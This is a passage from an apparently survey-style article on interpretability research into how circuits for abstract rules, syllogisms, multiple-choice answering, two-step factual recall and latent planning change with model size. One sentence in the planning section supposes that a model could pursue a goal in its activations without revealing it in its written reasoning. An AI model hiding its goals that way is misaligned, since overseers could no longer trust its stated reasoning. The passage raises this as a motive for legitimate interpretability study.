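Li and Webb next varied the training data. To measure whether a model represented the rule independently of the tokens, they averaged its activations at the third token over many ABB prompts and subtracted the same average for ABA prompts. Adding this difference to the model's activations on an ABA prompt with new tokens should make it answer as if the rule were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this happens.

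| What varied | Flip rate with little diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | about 0% (200 prompts) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens), 5% (100 tokens) | close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role | about 0% (all tokens) | 98% (no tokens) |

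The first row is weak evidence about mechanisms, because models trained on very few prompts memorized them and failed on new ones. In the third row, the ten rules were also longer than the two, so the number of rules may not be the only cause. The last row is the most informative. Models trained with every token always in the same role still did almost perfectly on new prompts of that kind, but they had apparently learned which tokens belong to which role. When Li and Webb swapped the roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with a larger vocabulary still applied the rule.

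Diversity may affect when the abstract solution appears more than whether it appears. Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a model first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the 50-token and 100-token models far past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, as if the models had replaced a statistical shortcut with the rule.

The architecture mattered much less. Transformers with modified attention reached flip rates of about 90% to 100%. A plain network of 17 million parameters with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps. This result strengthens the claim about data but weakens the one about mechanisms, because a network without attention can't contain symbol abstraction heads. A high flip rate therefore shows only that a network represents the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the tokens. Li and Webb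 acknowledge that they don't know how the network without attention does this.

These experiments make it unlikely that symbol abstraction heads need billions of parameters. Li and Webb's models have the same design as GPT-2 small, yet only the models trained on the task formed these heads reliably. The obvious difference is that Li and Webb's models were trained only to track the roles of random tokens, which a model seldom needs to do to predict ordinary text.

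Size could still matter for two reasons. First, a model trained on ordinary text has to fit the mechanism in alongside everything else it learns, which Li and Webb's models didn't have to do. (A later section discusses why rare tasks might favor larger models.) Second, small models still lack the full set of three stages. GPT-2 has candidates for the last two stages but not the first, and Li and Webb's models have only the first. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads develop only when the rules are more varied and it is less certain which rule applies, but they haven't tested this.

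### Syllogisms

Syllogisms also require the model to combine statements about arbitrary terms. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) used prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which should continue with "C". An answer counted as correct if the model gave "C" a higher probability than "B", the middle term that links the two premises.

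Ordinary induction gives the wrong answer here. The words "A are" have appeared once before, followed by "B", so a model that can only continue a repeated phrase will consistently prefer "B" and do worse than guessing.

Kim and colleagues report that average performance on three versions of the task rose by 439% from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. If this refers to average accuracy, the small model can't have scored above 19%, since the medium model can't have scored above 100%. Guessing would give 50%, so the small model would have a strong tendency toward the wrong answer, which the medium model somehow overcomes.

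To find out how, Kim and colleagues traced the circuit in GPT-2 medium. For their main corruption, they replaced the second "B" with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C." The premises no longer connect, so "C" doesn't follow, and "B" becomes the better continuation. They then copied activations from the intact prompt into the corrupted one to see which brought back "C".

The circuit begins at the second "B". Four induction heads in layers 5 to 7 match it with the first "B", so this position now holds the information that the term is repeated. Head 10 of layer 11 acts at the position of "C" and attends most to the second "B". Kim and colleagues examined what this head writes for each letter of the alphabet and found that it lowers the logit of whatever letter it attends to, so it writes something like "not B" at the position of "C". Mover heads in later layers carry information from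 the positions of the terms to the end of the prompt, where the logit of "C" rises above that of "B".

This resembles the indirect-object circuit, which also suppresses a repeated item, and the two may share a component. Patching showed that head 1 of layer 19 contributes positively to the syllogism task, and Merullo and colleagues found a suppressing head with the same number in GPT-2 medium. If both papers number heads the same way, the model reuses this head across the two tasks, much as it reuses components for colored objects.

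Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words, using some true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal.") and some false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond."). The circuit was still necessary, but other heads that encode knowledge about the world also influenced the answer. The researchers also tried other forms of syllogism that are valid whatever their terms. Keeping only the circuit's heads preserved performance, and removing them destroyed it, in every form where GPT-2 medium reached at least 60% accuracy, so the result covers only forms the model had already learned.

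Models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families showed similar suppression and information flow. The contributions of individual heads became more complex in larger models. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that world knowledge interferes more as models grow. But the same pattern could arise if larger models spread each step over more heads, as Tigges and colleagues found for simpler tasks, so it doesn't by itself show that larger models reason less formally.

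### The letter of the right answer

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They used MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Each question has four answers labeled A to D, so random guessing gets about 25% right. They scored three sizes of Chinchilla in two ways, by which letter the model ranked highest and by which answer text it ranked highest.

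| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has a little of the necessary knowledge but can't use it to pick the letter of the correct answer. To confirm this, Lieberum and colleagues made up questions that need no knowledge, in which the model only has to choose the option containing a given random token. The two smaller models did no better than chance on these either.

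The researchers looked for the components that produce the answer letter in the 70-billion-parameter model. For each head and MLP, they calculated the direct effect on the logit of the right letter and subtracted its average effect on all four letters. For example, if A is right, a component that adds 3 to the logit of A and 1 to each of the others has a net effect of 1.5. This isolates the choice among the letters, so a component that raises all four equally scores zero, even though it may be the reason the model answers with a letter at all.

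Of the model's more than 5,000 components, 45 (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect, averaged over 128 questions from six topics the model does well on. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different correct letter, the model switched to that letter with almost its normal performance. These 45 components are only the end of the circuit, so their number doesn't show how large the whole circuit is.

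Some heads in this group, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, attend from the last position in the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. They rely on head 18 of layer 24, which moves information from the text of the right answer to the last position. This head adds little to the logits directly, but replacing its output had one of the largest total effects the researchers measured.

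The final step in the largest of these models is therefore much like that of the name movers in GPT-2 small. So the smaller Chinchilla models may lack the earlier step that determines where the head attends, although Lieberum and colleagues didn't trace circuits in those models.

They tried to work out which features a correct letter head uses. On ordinary MMLU questions, they could reduce its queries, keys and values to three dimensions each without losing performance. The queries and keys seemed to combine two features. One distinguishes answer labels from other tokens, and the other encodes a position in a list, such as "third item". If the third answer is right, the head attends to the third label and copies "C".

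This explanation held only partly when the labels were random letters instead of A to D, even though the third label was still third. The head must therefore also use something about the familiar letters or their usual order. Lieberum and colleagues describe their results as mixed. Their methods located the important heads in a model with 70 billion parameters without much difficulty, but knowing where a head attends on one kind of prompt didn't let them predict its behavior on another.

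Individual components were also hard to interpret. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers found no satisfying explanation for this. They suggested that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong, and that backup behavior may have distorted some of the results. Either possibility would fit what McGrath and colleagues saw in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

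In this family, the ability appears somewhere between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and no model in between was tested. Lieberum and colleagues don't think the task requires a model that large, and consider it more likely that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data. They didn't test this, but Li and Webb's results make it more plausible, since models with under 100 million parameters developed an abstract mechanism when given the right data. A direct test would be to train a 7-billion-parameter model on more multiple-choice questions and see whether correct letter heads form.

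## Two-step factual reasoning without written steps

A model that reads "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" should continue with "Yoko Ono". To reach that answer by reasoning, it has to identify John Lennon as the performer and then recall who he married. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity because he connects the two facts, even though the prompt doesn't name him.

The task is easier for a model that can write its steps down. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text, and every layer can use it to look up his spouse. A model that must answer immediately has to identify Lennon and then look up his spouse in a single pass through its layers. This is a very simple form of latent reasoning. Two lookups in a row need more layers than one, so we might expect larger models, which usually have more layers, to be better at this task.

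A model can answer correctly without taking both steps. Many texts mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model could link them directly. To test for the two steps, researchers look for the bridge, John Lennon, in the model's activations, or teach models new facts that no existing text combines.

### Finding the bridge and using it in Llama 2

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) measured the two steps separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, an open database of facts. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied rules over meaningless tokens.)

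The test for whether a model finds the bridge, here John Lennon, applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at the end of the description "the performer of 'Imagine'", as if it were the final vector. For each layer, this gives a log-probability for the first token of Lennon's name. The test then changes the prompt so that it no longer describes Lennon, either by naming another song or by changing the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Imagine'". It counts a success when the original prompt gives Lennon's name a higher score than the changed one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

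To measure whether the model uses the bridge, they compared its predictions after the two-step prompt with those after "The spouse of John Lennon is". Their measure of agreement is

C = −½ · H(p₁, p₂) − ½ · H(p₂, p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the next-token probabilities after the one-step and two-step prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when two sets of probabilities match better. They nudged the residual stream at one layer in the direction that most increased the score for Lennon's name and checked whether C started to rise. If it did, they counted a success. An untrained model succeeded half the time. The test doesn't require the right answer, only the same one, so it still works if the model is mistaken about whom Lennon married.

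The table gives the success rate at the best layer of each model.

| Llama 2 model | Finds the bridge (song changed) | Finds the bridge (relation changed) | Uses the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Larger models found the bridge more often but didn't use it more often. Nearly all of the improvement in finding it came between 13 and 70 billion parameters. The number of prompt types with a success rate above 80% rose from 18 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest for finding the bridge when the song changed, but fell from 10 to 5 for using it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the way models are pretrained may limit the second step, but they didn't test either explanation. They also point to Press and colleagues (2023), who found that as models grew, they improved faster at answering single questions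 than at combining the answers.

The figures for finding the bridge are weaker evidence than they appear. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the 71% comes from the last layer, where the score is the log-probability that Lennon's name comes next. If the name became readable only there, the model could not use it for the second step, because no layers would remain to look up the spouse. The test with a changed relation avoids this problem in the same model, since its best layer was layer 20 of 32, and it shows a larger gain with size.

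There is also little sign that one step leads to the other. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both tests succeeded on 46% of prompts when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. But the tests succeeded separately on 71% and 64% of prompts, so both would succeed on about 45% even if they were unrelated. Results varied widely between prompt types. Both tests succeeded on more than 64% of prompts for 7 of the 52 types in the smallest model, 3 in the middle model and 12 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

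The test for using the bridge also records only whether C rises or falls, not by how much, so a larger model could rely on the bridge more heavily without getting a higher score.

### A bridge that arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each step happens. They studied six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families and started from 82,020 two-step questions. For each model, they discarded questions it could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of 'Imagine' is". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

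They used a method called Patchscopes to find out what an activation encodes. It copies the activation into another prompt that contains short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x". If the model then describes John Lennon in place of "x", the activation must have carried information about him. Patchscopes can detect an entity in early layers, where the output matrix used by Yang and colleagues would not yet rank the entity's name highly.

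In all six models, Lennon typically became readable at "Imagine" in the early layers, and Yoko Ono became readable later, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer where each first appeared on questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable | Answer first readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
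| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Between the two steps, information has to move from "Imagine" to the last token. Biran and colleagues looked for this transfer by blocking attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time, and by checking whether the bridge became readable at the last token. At least one of their methods detected the transfer for 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

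A deeper model doesn't necessarily complete the first lookup at an earlier fraction of its depth. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge (the result of the first lookup) appears about 28% of the way through the layers and the final answer at 42%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they appear at 34% and 38%. These are averages over different sets of questions, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign in them that the larger model's 48 extra layers leave more room between the steps.

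The models often found the bridge even when they answered wrongly. Biran and colleagues could read it at "Imagine" for 41% to 78% of the wrongly answered questions, compared with 46% to 75% of the others. They attribute the errors to facts being stored in particular layers. If the layers that store Lennon's marriage come before the layer where the model identifies Lennon, the model can't use them after identifying him.

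They tested this with back-patching, a form of activation patching. It runs the model twice on the same question and copies an activation from a later layer in the first run to an earlier layer at the same position in the second. The information about Lennon could then pass through the intermediate layers again, without any new parameters or training.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected by back-patching at "Imagine" | Wrong answers corrected by back-patching at the last token |
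|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

At the last token, back-patching worked best when it moved activations from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts. But Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any combination of source and target layers produced the right answer, and there are 496 combinations in a 32-layer model and 3,160 in an 80-layer one. If the right answer was already among the model's leading candidates, one of these changes might have pushed it to the top for some other reason. Because models with more layers get more attempts, it is also hard to tell whether the high correction rate in Llama 3 70B has anything to do with its size.

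If lateness is the main problem, the bridge should appear in later layers on questions that models get wrong than on those they get right. On average, it appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Lateness may explain some failures, but these averages don't suggest it explains most of them.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

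Even in Biran and colleagues' data, at the last token, the answer became readable before the bridge in three of the six models, on average, although the bridge had appeared earlier at "Imagine". In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the step-by-step account fails for longer questions. They used Patchscopes on questions that combine two, three or four facts, in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters.

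The next table compares the average layer where the first bridge appears at the subject (the equivalent of "Imagine") with the layer where the answer appears at the last token. It covers questions that the model answered correctly when it also got each separate fact right.

| Facts combined | First bridge, Llama 3 8B | Answer, Llama 3 8B | First bridge, GPT-J | Answer, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
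| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

With two facts, both models encode the bridge before the answer, which matches what Biran and colleagues found for questions like the one on "Imagine". With four facts, Llama 3 encodes the answer before the first bridge. GPT-J's averages don't show this reversal, though with three facts its answer appears slightly before the second bridge. Liu and colleagues also report that reversals on individual questions become more common as the number of facts grows.

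They propose that the model can recall likely answers at the last token in early layers, using the wording of the question without needing the bridges first, and that attention in later layers selects the right one. For example, a question that ends by asking for a continent has few possible answers, so a model could have the right one among its candidates early on. Unlike Biran and colleagues, Liu and colleagues didn't filter out questions that models can answer from a fragment, so some of the early answers may be guesses of this kind.

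An answer that is readable early may also have little effect on the output. Liu and colleagues corrupted activations at different positions and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting the last few tokens in early layers did more harm than corrupting the subject. In Llama 3, it did much less harm than corrupting the subject, even though the answer appears earliest in that model. The early answer in Llama 3 may therefore be mostly a by-product, while the final answer still comes through the subject.

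Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models rely more on such early recall. They compared two models that are close in size but differ in age and training data, and they tested no larger ones, so their result isn't evidence of a trend with parameter count.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed the bridge in Claude 3.5 Haiku (released by Anthropic in October 2024) instead of only reading it from the activations, and the model's answer changed too. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which the bridge is Texas and Haiku's normal completion is "Austin".

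The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder of 30 million features and drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the output on this prompt. They then simplified the graph by grouping related features. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activate features that promote "Austin".

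The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features stayed active. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku continue with words that weren't capitals.

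They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from whichever state the features represent. The same swap worked with some places that aren't US states, but it sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

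In the graph, some influence also goes directly from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses both this shortcut and the two-step route at the same time. This makes it harder to say simply that a model reasons or that it remembers. A difference in size could affect how much a model relies on each route without removing either.

One example doesn't show how often Haiku reasons this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes, including the one on rhyme planning covered in a later section. The interventions also pushed features to negative multiples of their normal values, a larger change than an ordinary ablation makes.

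Haiku alone is weak evidence about the effect of size, because Anthropic hasn't published its parameter count. Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model, is more useful here. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a website for making and sharing attribution graphs, has a graph of Gemma-2 2B completing the same Dallas prompt with "Austin". The graph suggests that small models can have a counterpart to Haiku's circuit, but it is only a hypothesis about the model until interventions confirm it. As with Haiku, the test is whether replacing Texas with California inside the model changes the answer to Sacramento.

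The two graphs aren't suitable for comparing circuit sizes. Gemma's comes from transcoders with about 16,000 features in each of its 26 layers, or roughly 430,000 in all, a seventieth of the number available for Haiku. Haiku's transcoder also lets a feature write to several later layers, while Gemma's transcoders handle each layer separately. A simpler graph for Gemma could therefore result from its coarser transcoders rather than a smaller circuit.

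### Facts that no text combines

Biran and colleagues' filter removes some shortcuts, but it can't rule out that a model has read the complete answer in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training models further on facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each fact in a separate document. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

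The training data covered 693 such chains. For 450 of them, it also included the combined question, answered both with and without written steps, so that models could learn what the task required. The test used the other 243. Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and did well on the test when they could write out their steps, but performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

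Balesni and colleagues then tried to help Llama 3 8B do the lookups in the right order by training facts like Russ's marriage only into the first 12 or so layers and facts like Hay's birthplace only into the next 12. The model still failed. They also rewarded it during training for representing the bridge in layer 10, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

The failed attempt to fix the order counts against the idea that models fail simply because they find the bridge too late. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were scattered randomly over the layers and their order were the only obstacle, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck. Accuracy should then be around 50%, well above chance.

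The models could combine facts under some conditions, however. Llama 3 8B scored above chance when the two facts appeared together in a training document or in the prompt. More surprisingly, it could combine an invented fact with a real one it had learned in its original training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favorite programming language, then asked who had created her favorite language.

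The experiment used 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without written steps, it correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions, or roughly three in ten of those for which it had both facts. No training text connects Nadia to the creator of Scala, so the model can't have memorized these answers. This is good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can do two-step latent reasoning, though not reliably.

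### Why a known fact can fail as the second step

Balesni and colleagues couldn't fully explain why one real fact made such a difference. They speculated that a model learns to represent Hay differently when she is the answer to a question than when she is the subject of one, so the result of the first lookup doesn't work as the input to the next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account along these lines in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on a small transformer they trained from scratch.

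Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities and on 273,600 two-step questions with their answers. The questions used only 95% of the facts, and the other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own. The researchers then tested the model on new two-step questions. The last column shows the accuracy of a modified model described below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
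|---|---|---|---|
| used in two-step training | used in two-step training | perfect, after long training | 100% |
| only seen alone | used in two-step training | improved later in training | 97% |
| used in two-step training | only seen alone | near chance | 97% |
| only seen alone | only seen alone | near chance | 84% |

The standard model could answer a two-step question when it had seen the first fact only on its own, but not when this was true of the second fact. Suppose the model learns Lennon's marriage as a single fact. The lower layers can already find "Yoko Ono", and the upper layers only have to pass the answer to the output. In the two-step question, the lower layers first have to find Lennon, so the upper layers have to look up his spouse. They never learned to do that because his marriage never appeared as a second step in training.

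Zhang and colleagues tested this in several ways. They found that the model had formed a representation of the bridge by layer 5. For the kinds of question the model could answer, they replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact, and late in training the model still answered correctly. A linear formula could predict the final layer's output from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, as expected if the upper layers do little more than pass the answer on, but it worked much less well for two-step questions. When the researchers trained only the upper layers to look up the isolated facts from internal representations, the model improved substantially on the questions it had failed.

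The looped model uses the same parameters for its top four layers as for its bottom four, so the upper layers can do any lookup that the lower ones have learned. It succeeds where the standard model fails, despite having half as many distinct layers, so the standard model's failure wasn't due to a lack of parameters. Looped models with more trainable layers did better, though, so size still made some difference. Versions trained on real facts from Wikidata also worked, with 62% to 66% accuracy on questions whose two facts had each appeared in training only on their own.

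This account fits Balesni and colleagues' results well. Hay's birthplace had never served as a second step during training, so the models couldn't use it as one. Who created Scala is a real fact, and the original training data may well have included sentences that required the model to reach it through a description, though nobody has checked this for Llama 3. In Balesni and colleagues' study, the order of facts across layers wasn't enough to restore two-step reasoning, so new facts may also need the right kind of representation.

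It could also explain why finding the bridge improved with size in Llama 2 while using it didn't. Larger models generally recall more facts, which helps them find the bridge. Whether a fact can serve as a second step would depend on how often the training text uses it that way, and adding parameters doesn't change the text. This is an extrapolation from an eight-layer model to models with up to 80 layers, and it is less certain than the finding itself. (A later section takes up the related question of how size affects the learning of rare tasks.)

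### Accuracy without written steps in frontier models

Balesni and colleagues also tested frontier models on Biran and colleagues' questions about real people and places. The models were less accurate without written steps, but the difference may be shrinking as models grow. Such a trend would be compatible with the Llama 2 result, because a larger model may answer more real questions correctly by storing more of the separate facts, memorizing more answers to the full questions from its training data, or combining facts more reliably.

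Tests with invented facts can separate these possibilities, but so far they provide little evidence about the effect of size. Without written steps, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both performed at chance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced it, so its failure does not show what current frontier models can do. The more informative test, in which one fact is invented and the other is real, covered only Llama 3 8B. Balesni and colleagues say it remains unclear how latent two-step reasoning changes with model size. Running the test with one invented fact on several sizes of one model family, and dividing each score by how often the model knows both facts, would measure how well models combine facts separately from how many they know.

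## Planning a word before writing it

A language model writes one token at a time, but the right token sometimes depends on a word that comes later. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, and the second line of a couplet has to lead up to a rhyme. A model could improvise, choosing each word to fit the text so far and choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. Or it could represent the rhyming word in advance and use it to choose the words that lead there. Researchers call this second method latent planning.

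### The rabbit couplet

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of latent planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they had expected to find improvisation. They asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the features that contributed to "rabbit", they found that an important group was active at the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit".

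The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the rhyme. In the attribution graph for "like", they promoted features that are normally active just before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed both rhymes and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the final word changed only when that token was the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the features for "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

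In that example, the whole line leads up to the new word. In another, "who tried to be helpful and green", "green" seems just added at the end. The 70% therefore measures how often the features determine the last word, and the features may shape the rest of the line less often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or Haiku may not always plan.

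### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define latent planning as the combination of forward and backward planning, both of which researchers can test for in any model. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. They study latent planning partly because a model that plans in its activations could pursue a goal without revealing it in its written reasoning.

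They illustrate the difference between forward and backward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning. But the representation probably doesn't influence the word "is", which would come next whatever the capital was, so this would not be backward planning.

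Many earlier studies treated a probe's ability to predict a later word as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this evidence is too weak, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses and can also succeed when the task requires no planning. For example, if a model continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict numbers far ahead.

They demonstrated the problem with a test modeled on *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a probe on the prompt's last token to predict which of four common animals the model would choose. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B and nearly 0.6 for Qwen-3 8B and 32B, but less than 0.5 for the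 other Qwen-3 models.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the decoded information determined the choice, the model should have switched to the other animal. It did so less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. They replaced the activations at only one token, so a plan spread over several tokens could have survived. But the words before the animal also show little sign of backward planning. For example, one model wrote "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

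### "An accountant" in five sizes of Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also tested the behavior of the 32-billion-parameter model, but had no transcoders for it. In their three main tasks, the form of the next word depends on the word after it.

| Task | Example prompt | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|---|
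| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | "an" | "accountant" |
| is/are | "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there" | "is" | "1" |
| el/la (Spanish) | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | "el" | "pulpo" (octopus) |

The a/an task had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which needed "an". The researchers placed one completed example before each description so that the model would answer with an article and a noun. All the models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always chose "a", even before "accountant". The 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models chose "an" in some of the cases that needed it, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80%.

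The smaller models can usually work out the noun, even though they fail at this task. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, even the smallest models usually produced the expected word, and those above 4 billion parameters did so more than 80% of the time. The is/are task shows this more clearly. Every model produced the right number when given the right verb, but when small models had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use its result to choose the verb.

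### From the noun back to the article

The feature circuits show how the larger models choose an article to fit the upcoming noun. In Qwen-3 14B, the description of someone who handles financial records activates features for "accountant". These activate features that promote "an", which the model then writes. Hanna and Ameisen call the "accountant" features planning features, although these features seem to represent the word in any context.

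To find such features automatically, they looked for ones that were active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most. They then set the activations of these planning features to zero where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had not.

Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Amplifying them worked slightly better in larger models but also helped the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these already have a usable link from noun to article. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because the models choose "a" by default. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features didn't help.

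The "accountant" features might add directly to the logit of "an", without any intermediate step, while other features promote both "a" and "an" because the sentence needs an article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features but froze all the others, so only the direct effect remained. Setting the planning features to zero did less harm than when the other features could change, and amplifying them made the result worse as often as better. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

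Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word split into several tokens, so that writing "an" only starts the unit and requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in the is/are task, where "is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a unit. Features for "1" promote "is", and setting them to zero or amplifying them has the expected effects. This is a good answer, but in both tasks the planned word comes immediately after the word it determines, so the results show planning only over a very short distance.

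Hanna and Ameisen found mixed results in the other languages they tested. In Spanish, no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, the noun determines the measure word before it, somewhat as English uses "loaf" with "bread". When they swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, they got the expected measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model, rising to 52% in the largest. Freezing the other features roughly halved the success rate.

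### Couplets in Qwen-3

To write a couplet, a model has to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on topics from friendship to the weather, then asked each model for a second line. They checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", are counted as rhymes.

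In the larger models' circuits, most of the computation happens late in the second line, and there is little sign of a plan when the line begins. Toward the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention heads bring the rhyme features from there forward, and these promote a suitable last word. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features that detect the approaching line end, models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens too early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

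To test whether the models plan ahead, the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial, since these models rhyme only 50% to 60% of the time without intervention.

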